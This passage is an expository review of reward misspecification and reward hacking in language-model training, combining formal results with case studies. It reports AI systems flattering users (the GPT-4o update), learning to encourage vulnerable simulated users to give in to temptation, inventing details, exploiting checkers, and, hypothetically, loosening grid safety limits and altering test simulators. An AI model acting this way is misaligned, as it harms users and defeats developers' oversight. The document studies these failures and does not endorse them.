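where π₀(y) is the original probability of output y, and k measures how strongly training favours high scores. We can apply the same formula to the delivery robot, starting from a random choice among its 10,000 jobs. As before, the learned reward is 1 for an ordinary job and 2 for crossing the railway, which is really worth −1,000.

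| k | Share of jobs at the railway | Average learned reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1.0001 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 1.015 | −13.6 |
| 10 | 69% | 1.69 | −687 |
| 15 | 99.7% | 1.997 | −997 |

Between k = 0 and k = 5, the average learned reward rises by 1.5%, which would look like a modest improvement, even though the average true reward falls by more than 14.

The usual tests of reward models can miss this. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that benchmarks measure accuracy on fixed sets of outputs, which may differ a lot from what the model produces during training. According to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this difference grows as training continues, because developers fit the reward to the original model's outputs and then apply it to a model that keeps changing. *Reward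 Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that average scores fail to capture disagreements about the highest-scoring outputs, which affect training more than the other outputs do.

### Rewards that leave something out

The bound limits how much harm an error can do, but optimisation might still happen to avoid the errors. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies conditions under which optimisation can't avoid them. In its model, people care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each. Limited resources force trade-offs between attributes, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. The machine maximises a proxy for the true reward, and the proxy omits at least one attribute.

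Their first theorem is that if the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes, and score higher.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If no attribute can fall below 0, the best allocation is 5 of each, for a total of 20. A machine that maximises only revenue and engagement produces about 7.1 of each and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, true utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, whichever two attributes the proxy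 includes.

A second theorem gives two conditions under which the harm has no limit, meaning that optimising any fixed proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes true utility below any given level. The first is that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or worse than that level. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that such a proxy can be exactly right as long as the omitted attributes keep their starting values. An incomplete reward could therefore pass a test. For example, if nobody in the test data goes near a railway, a reward that leaves out the danger of railways has no errors on that data.

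In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first theorem but thinks the second has the wrong condition. In one example, people care equally about happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below 0, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. A machine that maximises only happiness ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If the world started with 3 of each, the total falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started with 2 of each, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, even though the example satisfies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition on trade-offs. In this second case, the machine does no net harm because beauty can't fall below 0.

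That condition also excludes every true utility function with a lowest possible value. Neth objects that optimising a proxy can clearly be harmful even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted attribute is currently above its minimum and every possible state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present. When the condition holds, the first theorem implies that fully optimising the proxy leaves people worse off than when they started. Actual Balance correctly separates the two cases, since it holds when the world starts with 3 of each attribute and fails when it starts with 2 of each. It is also easy to believe when the omitted attribute is something vital, such as whether anyone gets hurt.

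The argument still only shows what happens in the long run, and Neth points out that it doesn't establish how soon things get worse. It also doesn't cover a reward that includes everything people care about but gets the weights wrong.

### Catastrophic proxies

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) asks whether a test of a learned reward can rule out disaster. In its model, an optimiser takes a reward function and a starting distribution over states of the world, and moves probability towards states that score higher. With zero power, it leaves the distribution unchanged. As its power grows, the average score never falls, and in the limit all the probability is on states that score as close to the maximum as we like. The tilting formula is one such optimiser.

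A learned reward is a catastrophic proxy if every optimiser, from every starting distribution, eventually brings the average true value down to that of the worst possible state. For an η-catastrophic proxy, a weaker version, the average only has to fall to some level η or below.

The simplest case has N states, each with a score between 0 and 1. A proxy passes the test if its scores differ from the true scores in at most a fraction β of the states. If no state has a true score of 1, some catastrophic proxy passes the test if and only if β is at least 1/N. One such proxy matches the true scores except in the worst state, which it scores as 1. Because this proxy has only one error, only a test that allows no errors excludes it.

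Cross and colleagues illustrate this with two trains approaching a junction. The machine sets two switches, and the trains crash if both turn.

| Setting | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The learned value is correct for three out of four settings, but a machine that maximises it crashes the trains. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, so the test would have to rule out even one error among them.

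If some states have a true score of 1, a catastrophic proxy also has to lower the scores of all of them, because nothing can score above 1. With 100 states, nine of them perfect, it needs at least ten errors. This result requires at least three different true scores, and it depends on the fixed scale. If the learned reward can be any number, as is common for neural networks, a single error can still put the worst state on top.

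For a continuous world, Cross and colleagues use a more realistic test, which ignores differences smaller than some tolerance and allows a small share of larger ones. They prove that however strict the test is, some catastrophic proxy passes it. The proof adds a thin spike to the true value function at its lowest point, so that the worst state gets the highest score. The spike can be made thin enough to keep the share of detected errors below the limit. The result assumes that no single point has a positive probability of being tested. If the test always included the worst state, it could exclude a complete catastrophe, but a proxy that leads to states almost as bad could still pass.

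A third result covers the wrong weights that Neth mentions. Suppose people value two attributes at 2a + b, the machine maximises a + 2b, and a and b are at least 0 and add up to at most 10. People would choose 10 of a, worth 20 to them, but the machine produces 10 of b, worth only 10 to them. Cross and colleagues prove that if the machine's reward gives weight to all the right attributes, the machine ends up in a state where no attribute can increase without another decreasing. It could be any such state, including the one people like least. For example, a restaurant's machine that is rewarded for both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody. The outcome can be the worst possible one only if the set of feasible states has an unusual shape, so this result is less bleak than the other two.

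These theorems don't establish how often training produces a catastrophic proxy. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the thin spike an unnatural function. Estimating the probability would require assumptions about which reward functions training tends to produce. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, but they note that what counts as simple depends on the programming language. They recommend limiting optimisation, for example with quantilizers, which choose at random from the top-scoring actions.

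### How much information a safe reward would need

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to tell a machine to prevent disaster, rather than looking for one reward that leads to it. The machine in their model knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected reward. The reward depends only on outcomes, and the designer has to choose the reward before learning which outcomes the environment makes possible.

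Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as any result below a chosen threshold between two values. The higher one, the contemporary value, is the best average result of a policy chosen without any information about the environment or about what people want. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. The primordial value is the best average result of a machine that knows its environment perfectly but maximises a reward unrelated to what people want. They expect this value to be far lower, because a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal could rearrange the world to suit that goal.

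In a simplified version of their main theorem, every outcome is either safe, with a value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. Let q be the share of outcomes that are safe, v the safety threshold, and p the probability that any given outcome is attainable. To keep the average value at or above v, the learned reward must contain at least this many bits of information about the true one:

(1/p) · [ v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q)) ]

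The expression in square brackets is a KL divergence. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer, because it takes more information to pick one out. The factor 1/p arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, so the reward has to pick out enough safe outcomes that the machine can attain at least one. If one outcome in 100 is safe, the threshold is 0.5 and each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the reward needs about 2.3 million bits. At one bit per comparison, people would have to make at least 2.3 million comparisons.

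Marklund and colleagues expect the real number to be astronomically larger. For a coding agent that runs a company's software, they estimate that describing one outcome might take terabytes and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem counts only the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the bits needed to describe it. If one outcome in 100 is safe, picking one out takes about seven bits, however long its description. So the number is astronomical only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare.

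The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, which is plainly false of human values. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes so that each group shares one value, while the values of different groups remain independent. They argue that this barely helps if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. It would help a great deal if a few broad categories captured what people care about. For example, a machine can nearly always attain some outcome in which nobody gets hurt, so the factor 1/p for that group is close to 1.

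The theorem shows that the danger comes from the agent's competence. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An agent that acted at random would struggle to get a single change accepted. A capable agent rewarded for reducing outages might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, and loosen the safety limits that trigger them. It might also alter the simulator that engineers use to test the software. The designer can correct any one of these failures after noticing it, but can't list them all in advance.

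They also prove that limited optimisation can be useful. Even if the learned reward contains very little information about the true one, a machine that optimises a suitable reward weakly enough can do better than the current value, as long as the policies it starts from aren't all equally good.

### Errors that training finds and errors it misses

A learned reward can contain errors that training never finds. The best evidence on which errors training does find comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks a language model's answers, for example against an answer key. Researchers can add errors to the checker while knowing the true reward. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of such errors and concluded that their structure matters more than their frequency.

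Random errors often do little harm. If the checker accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones at random, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.6, but correct answers still earn more. In general, the gap is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates, and training should still move in the right direction as long as the gap is positive. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards on 40% of questions. The model's score on a mathematics test still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without errors. But another model collapsed when the rewards on 30% of questions were wrong.

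Randomly overvaluing bad answers is not especially dangerous either. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's peak score on programming tests was 0.892 when the checker accepted 5% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct ones. The peak was 0.878 when the checker accepted half the wrong answers, and 0.896 when it rejected half the correct ones. Each figure comes from a single training run. Gupta and Joshi report another study in which accepting wrong answers was somewhat more harmful than rejecting correct ones.

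Unlike these errors, the errors in a learned reward stay the same from one attempt to the next, but they could still be unrelated to how bad an outcome is. Suppose a learned reward has no information about the railway, and gives each of the 10,000 jobs a value of 1 plus a fixed random error. A machine that picks the job with the highest score has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the railway. But if 9,999 of the jobs were disasters and the learned reward couldn't tell them apart from the safe one, the machine would almost certainly pick a disaster. Marklund and colleagues' model resembles the second case, since they assume that optimising an arbitrary reward usually ends badly.

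Overvaluation becomes dangerous when the model can learn to trigger it. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the task, and *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) ties it more closely to checkers that accept wrong answers than to checkers that reject correct ones. The model can learn to exploit such errors from repeated feedback, without seeing the checker's code. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled arithmetic experiment in which the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". The share of correct answers fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a faultless checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. The damage depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the model used it at the start.

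*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) shows that the average error can be misleading. One checker accepted wrong answers within a certain distance of the correct number. A second accepted only the half of that range on one side of the correct number. The second checker made fewer errors at first, but training with it gave worse results, probably because it pushed the model towards errors in one direction.

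If the model rarely or never produces a bad output, training may not reinforce it, even if its learned reward is high. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove this for a simple kind of policy trained by policy gradient, the standard way of training language models by reinforcement learning. The update towards an output is proportional to its current probability, so unlikely outputs gain probability slowly. If the learned reward is wrong only for sufficiently unlikely outputs, training on it gives almost the same policy as training on the true reward.

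This guarantee applies only for a limited time and weakens quickly. Suppose the rewards are wrong by up to 2, the features have length 1, and the two policies must differ by at most 0.01. The starting probability of the affected outputs must then be below about 1 in 2.2 million for one unit of training time, and below 1 in 49 billion for two.

But the bound is often too pessimistic. Suppose a policy has a separate parameter for each job, and the railway is the only job with an extra reward. Solving Shang and colleagues' equations shows that the railway takes about 90 times as long to make up half the policy's choices if it starts as one of 10,000 jobs rather than one of 100. Under the tilting formula, k only has to be twice as large. That formula describes where training would end if it ran long enough, and developers may stop well before that. In a real language model, however, outputs share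 parameters, so rewarding one output can also make similar ones more likely, including some that the model has never produced.

Undervaluing a good outcome is usually less harmful than overvaluing a bad one. If a learned reward wrongly gives −1,000 to a good path behind one gate, a robot can take a job elsewhere and lose little or nothing. Shang and colleagues find that an output whose learned reward is below the policy's starting average usually attracts no probability, so the error does no harm unless that output was the best one. Undervaluing a mediocre output can even speed up training, because policies can get stuck on mediocre outputs that are already common.

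However, undervaluing an acceptable outcome is harmless only if another acceptable outcome is available. If a train can avoid a collision only by braking, undervaluing braking is as dangerous as overvaluing the collision, because only the difference between the two rewards affects the choice.

### The assumptions behind the conclusion

A rare error can cause a catastrophe only if the policy can reach a terrible outcome and the learned reward ranks that outcome above the acceptable alternatives. Cross and colleagues prove that a test based on average agreement can't rule out such a reward, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Marklund and colleagues' result suggests that training is likely to do so, but only if nearly all the outcomes a capable machine might aim for are bad and people can't describe the safe ones in broad terms. Both conditions are debatable, and no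 experiment has measured either for human values in general.

The arguments also assume that the reward stays fixed while the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tests refitting the reward during training, with more weight on the recorded outputs that the current policy is likely to produce. This improved results on summarisation and chatbot tasks, but reweighting the data can't reveal the true reward of an outcome that isn't in it.

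Finally, optimisation has to find the error. A robot that learns by trial and error may make many deliveries before it tries the railway, and its developers may stop training before then. A robot that has a map of every gate and can calculate each job's learned reward before choosing would go to the railway on its first day.

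## Learned rewards that tested well and produced bad policies

Experiments on trained systems can show whether optimisation finds the errors in a learned reward. The clearest experiments use a task with a known true reward, so researchers can see when a policy scores well on the learned reward but badly on the true one. Companies that train chatbots have no true reward to check against, and they often learn about failures from their users.

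### Rewards that fail to train a second policy

In many reward-learning experiments, researchers train a reward and a policy together. A person compares clips of the policy's behaviour, the researchers refit the reward to the comparisons, and the policy trains on the updated reward. They usually report how well that policy performs. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, asked whether the finished reward could also train a new policy from scratch. They call the original policy the sampler and the new one the relearner. Both should do well if the reward has captured the task.

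McKinney and colleagues ran one of their tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner whose true reward is for moving forwards with little effort. A program that knew the true reward stood in for a person and compared 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips, making Boltzmann-rational mistakes. They varied how long the sampler practised between rounds of comparisons, up to 8 million steps in total. For each amount of practice, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each. More practice made the samplers better but the relearners worse, so a team that tested only its sampler would have chosen the settings that produced the worst rewards.

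McKinney and colleagues suspect the data was the cause. A well-practised sampler runs well in nearly every clip, so the comparisons contain little about flailing or how to get from flailing to running. A new policy starts by flailing, and the learned reward guides it poorly. The sampler had got through that stage under earlier versions of the reward.

Their other main test was a 20-by-20 grid divided by a wall with a narrow gap. The true reward favours staying in the inner half. The samplers soon stayed there, so the comparisons gave little information about the outer half, and the neural network sometimes gave an outer cell a higher reward than any inner cell. McKinney and colleagues calculated each relearner's policy directly from the learned reward, so the relearner was like the delivery robot with a map of every gate. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as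 many did much worse and earned almost no true reward.

With rewards averaged across five separately trained networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Averaging shrinks a spuriously high reward from one network when the other four don't share it. The samplers performed about the same with one network or five, so testing them would have revealed neither the problem nor the improvement.

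These tasks are small and simple, and the results varied even among them. In a 10 by 10 grid, giving the sampler more practice didn't noticeably harm the relearners. Earlier researchers also found relearning failures in Atari games, but McKinney and colleagues say it is unclear whether those have the same cause.

### True scores that rise and then fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how a language model's true score changes as it is optimised against a learned reward. Human judgements are expensive, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimised a language model's answers to score highly on the smaller reward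 models and tracked the gold score.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. They measured the distance d from the original model as the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score's improvement followed these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d (α − β ln d)

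Here α sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β sets how strongly further optimisation lowers it. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, for example, the improvement reaches 1.25 at d = 2.5 and is gone by d = 5, while the learned reward rises throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed its predictions up to n = 60,000.

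Larger reward models had a smaller β. With α unchanged, halving β doubles the best-of-n improvement at the peak. More data also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but it reached its peak at almost the same distance and did not over-optimise more than the smaller policy.

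Random noise in the learned reward can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the learned reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same variance. Half of any gain in the learned reward would then be noise, but the gold score would still rise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers that are unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for instance, the reward model may keep favouring length after it has stopped helping. The coverage bound allows this kind of error. The curves are averages over many prompts, so they don't show whether most answers got slightly worse or a few got much worse.

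The experiment also treats the gold model's labels as the truth, so it leaves out any difference between what people choose and what they want.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and worked out how the peak depends on the amount of data. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and chose the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score grew very slowly, roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the pattern continued, matching the improvement from 600 to 300,000 comparisons a second time would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

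Another option is to collect new comparisons on the trained policy's outputs and refit the reward. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four rounds of this with small models. The gold scores improved, but for most methods the gains tapered off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

### What the false part of the score consists of

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies from two families of small open models, Qwen and Llama, against two reward models built from the same families. Both reward models learned from comparisons labelled by gold models, and each predicted 79.8% of held-out comparisons correctly. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, they calculated what share of each policy's gain in learned reward had no matching gain in gold reward. They also asked the policies ordinary factual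 questions and questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist.

| Policy | Reward model | Gain with no gold reward behind it | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about things that don't exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before training | – | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | Before training | – | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
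| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model could check facts. The Qwen model gave higher rewards to confident details, and the policies trained on it invented such details almost every time. The Llama model gave higher rewards to signs of diligence, so its policies often explained how to look up an answer instead of giving one. Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not reveal these opposite failures. The training and test prompts rarely included unanswerable questions, so there was little evidence of how the reward models would score invented details.

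Accuracy better predicted the share of false gain. For a given policy, the two equally accurate reward models produced similar shares. In a separate best-of-64 test, the average share fell from 42% to 17% when the reward models were trained on 80,000 comparisons instead of 5,000.

Both reward models also gave sycophantic answers, meaning those that adopted a wrong answer the user had suggested, about the same reward as other answers, although their gold reward was much lower. Sycophancy persisted through training but didn't noticeably increase, whereas errors that earned extra learned reward grew.

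The gold score mostly levelled off instead of falling as it had in 2022. In one run it peaked at step 370 and stayed flat while the learned reward kept rising. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a penalty for moving away from the original model, which most of Gao and colleagues' runs didn't have. The policies had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, and the gold reward was itself the average of two learned models, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger systems.

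Performance still falls when training continues long enough. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained models for clinical counselling and creative writing. The learned reward rose continuously, while scores on external benchmarks eventually declined. Patterns that earned higher reward spread to most responses, and even to the models' reasoning, which the reward model didn't explicitly score.

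The Chinese company DeepSeek had a similar problem with a much larger model, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*. The company trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, judged by another DeepSeek model. That model judged each pair four times, with the two answers in random order, and the developers discarded close calls and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers. Even so, as the reward rose during training, the model being trained got worse at competitive programming problems. The developers responded by using learned preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage.

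This differs from cheating on programming tests, where engineers can repair the checker once they find the flaw. DeepSeek could tell from the programming problems that the helpfulness reward was teaching the model the wrong behaviour. Nobody has a program that can verify good counselling, although Baldo and colleagues note that developers have been moving from learned preference rewards to rewards that a program can verify, because these allow much longer training.

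### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

ChatGPT's training combines several reward signals, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to favour answers that agree with them. Each change in the update, including this signal, had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI's early assessment is that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

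A simple example shows why adding a signal can have such a sudden effect. Suppose the main reward scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering answer 1 higher. If the ratings have a weight of 0.2, the frank answer still wins by 0.1. If they have a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.1, as it does in every conversation with similar margins.

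Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which test a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of its release checks tested for it. OpenAI gave the positive results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

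The user trial was a poor check on this error because it relied partly on the same kind of feedback as the new reward signal. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct comparisons and patterns of use. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, the reward and the trial will both favour a flattering model. The behavioural model was misspecified because it treated a thumbs-up as evidence of a good answer, although people sometimes gave one because the answer pleased them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

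OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI noticed the sycophancy so quickly because it was common in ordinary conversations, and ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. A small trial would almost certainly miss a failure that affects one user in a million. After release, about 500 people a week could encounter it, and their complaints would be easy to miss among everyone else's.

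### Rare errors and general biases

The best-known example of a policy exploiting a rare error involves a reward that wasn't learned from data. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could keep circling and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and didn't finish the race, but on average it scored 20% more than human players. The score measures racing reasonably well when people are trying to win, but it fails badly for a manoeuvre they would have no reason to try.

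Anyone who watches the boat can see what is wrong with such a simple rule, but a neural network's reward is much harder to inspect. OpenAI suggested learning from human demonstrations or feedback as a remedy, but warned that neural-network reward functions might have unnatural regions of high reward. The outer half of McKinney and colleagues' grid had such regions.

The closest case in language models comes from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on the ratings of simulated users who wanted to talk about problems such as a temptation to take drugs. Most users rewarded sound advice, but the 2% whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot rewarded encouragement to give in. The chatbot was almost entirely harmless at first, but it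 learned to recognise these vulnerable users and encourage them to give in, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

This change would barely affect an average over all users, because at most 2% of conversations go wrong. The manipulative models also often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues could see the failure because they knew which users were vulnerable and examined those conversations separately.

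The experiment is limited as evidence about learned rewards because it used the ratings directly as the reward, with no reward model, and because the written descriptions may have made vulnerable users easier to identify than they would be in real life. A chatbot also can't choose its users the way the delivery robot could choose its jobs, so training made the harmful answer more common in a rare situation without making the situation itself more common.

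Sometimes a habit spreads beyond the situation in which training rewarded it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI examined, the reward signal for this personality tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins above other answers to the same problem. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so they mentioned goblins at about 78 times the rate of other answers.

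During training, mentions of goblins also rose in answers without the Nerdy setting, by nearly the same proportion as in answers with it. Developers then used some of the model's own outputs as training examples, which reinforced the habit. A later model, GPT-5.5, never had the Nerdy setting but mentioned goblins even more often than its predecessor. Users and employees noticed the word before any routine test detected it. The habit was harmless and easy to spot, because goblins are out of place in an answer about software. A habit of leaving out a relevant warning could spread in the same way and be much harder to notice.

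In the grid experiment, the boat race and the simulated vulnerable users, optimisation amplified an error that average results would miss or understate. In the goblin case, a quirk of the reward grew from a small start but did no serious harm. GPT-4o's sycophancy and the habits that Wang and colleagues measured were general biases, since both affected ordinary conversations. DeepSeek's helpfulness reward probably had one too, though the company published less detail. HalfCheetah fits neither description well, because the learned reward failed in a situation that was rare in its data but that every new policy starts in.

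None of these cases combines a learned reward, a deployed system and a rare catastrophe. That is only mildly reassuring, because the failures in deployed chatbots were discovered when many people ran into them. A failure that affected very few people would take longer to discover this way.

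## Keeping the policy close to familiar behaviour

Developers who can't find every error in a learned reward can still limit how hard they optimise it. They usually do this by keeping the trained policy close to one whose behaviour they already know, such as the language model before reinforcement learning. They hope an error that rarely mattered under the old policy will rarely matter under the new one.

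### The KL penalty

In RLHF, developers typically look for the policy π that maximises

E[r̂(y)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r̂(y) is the learned reward for output y, π₀ is the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence, measured in nats, is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) )

The tilting formula gives the policy that maximises this objective, with k = 1/λ, so halving the penalty doubles k.

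Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) explain in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty's main purpose is to keep the policy near the outputs used to train the reward model, where the reward model's errors should be small. Some developers adjust λ during training to hold the divergence near a target. The penalty helps in practice. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that a policy trained on an ordinary learned reward performed much better with the penalty than without it.

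But the KL divergence is an average over everything the new policy does, so it can stay small while one rare output becomes far more common. In the example of the 10,000 jobs, moving from k = 0 to k = 5 made the railway nearly 150 times as common, but the divergence between the two policies is only 0.06 nats. For comparison, generating two answers and keeping the better one produces a divergence of about 0.19 nats.

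### Why heavy-tailed errors defeat the penalty

Suppose a language model gives a worthless response with probability one in a billion, and the learned reward for it is wrongly 10,000. Raising its probability to one in a thousand costs

0.001 × ln(1,000,000) − 0.001 ≈ 0.013 nats

The last term comes from all the other responses, which become slightly less likely. Expected learned reward rises by 10, so the penalty would outweigh the gain only if λ were above about 780.

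One such response can raise the expected learned reward only so far. The problem has no limit if there is always a rarer response with a larger error, and whether there is depends on the tail of the error distribution. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential:

eᵗˣ · P(X > x) → ∞ for every t > 0

Otherwise it is light-tailed. The normal distribution has light tails, while financial returns have heavy ones. The table compares a heavy tail, where the probability of an error above x is x⁻²·²⁵, with a light one, where it is e⁻ˣ. In each case a policy raises the probability of an error above x to one in a thousand.

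| Errors above | Gain in expected learned reward | KL cost with the heavy tail | KL cost with the light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | At least 10 | 0.013 nats | 10 nats |
| 1,000,000 | At least 1,000 | 0.023 nats | 1,000 nats |

A policy that is content with a gain of 10 can raise errors above 1,000,000 to only one in 100,000, which costs 0.0002 nats with the heavy tail. In general, giving errors above x a probability of c/x adds about c to the expected learned reward and costs at most about

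(c/x) · ln( 1 / P(X > x) )

With the light tail, the logarithm grows as fast as x, so the KL divergence never falls much below c, whereas a heavy tail makes the logarithm grow more slowly than x, and the divergence shrinks towards zero as x grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that whenever the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, a policy can have an expected learned reward as high as we like and, at the same time, a KL divergence as close to zero as we like.

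They call the outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the original has almost the same average true reward, so "catastrophic" here means that training achieves almost nothing. For training to do real harm, the overrated outputs must also be extremely bad. If the response in the first example were truly worth −10,000, the same 0.013-nat change in the policy would lower the average true reward by 10.

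The penalty works much better if errors are light-tailed and independent of true reward, so that knowing an answer's error would not help anyone guess how good the answer is. Write the learned reward as v + x, where v is the true reward and x the error. Tilting multiplies an answer's probability by

exp(k(v + x)) = exp(kv) · exp(kx)

Because the two factors separate, true rewards have the same distribution as if developers had trained on the true reward with the same penalty. If true rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, their average rises by k, however large the errors are. The errors account for some of the KL divergence but do no other harm. If the errors are heavy-tailed, the average of exp(kx) is infinite, and no best policy exists.

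Independence is a strong assumption, but weaker versions of it may not be enough. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, true rewards follow a standard normal distribution. The learned reward is exact for answers worth less than −1 or more than 1, but for answers in between it has unbiased, normally distributed errors with a variance of 4. Almost all the very highest-scoring answers are then overrated middling ones, so selecting for ever higher scores leads to true rewards of at most 1.

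Heavy-tailed errors also cause problems for methods that don't use a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n sampling with up to 65,536 answers, drawing each answer's true reward and error independently. With normally distributed errors, the true reward of the chosen answer kept rising with n. In five of six simulations with moderately heavy-tailed errors, it peaked at around 100 to 1,000 answers and then declined. With the heaviest-tailed errors, it never rose noticeably.

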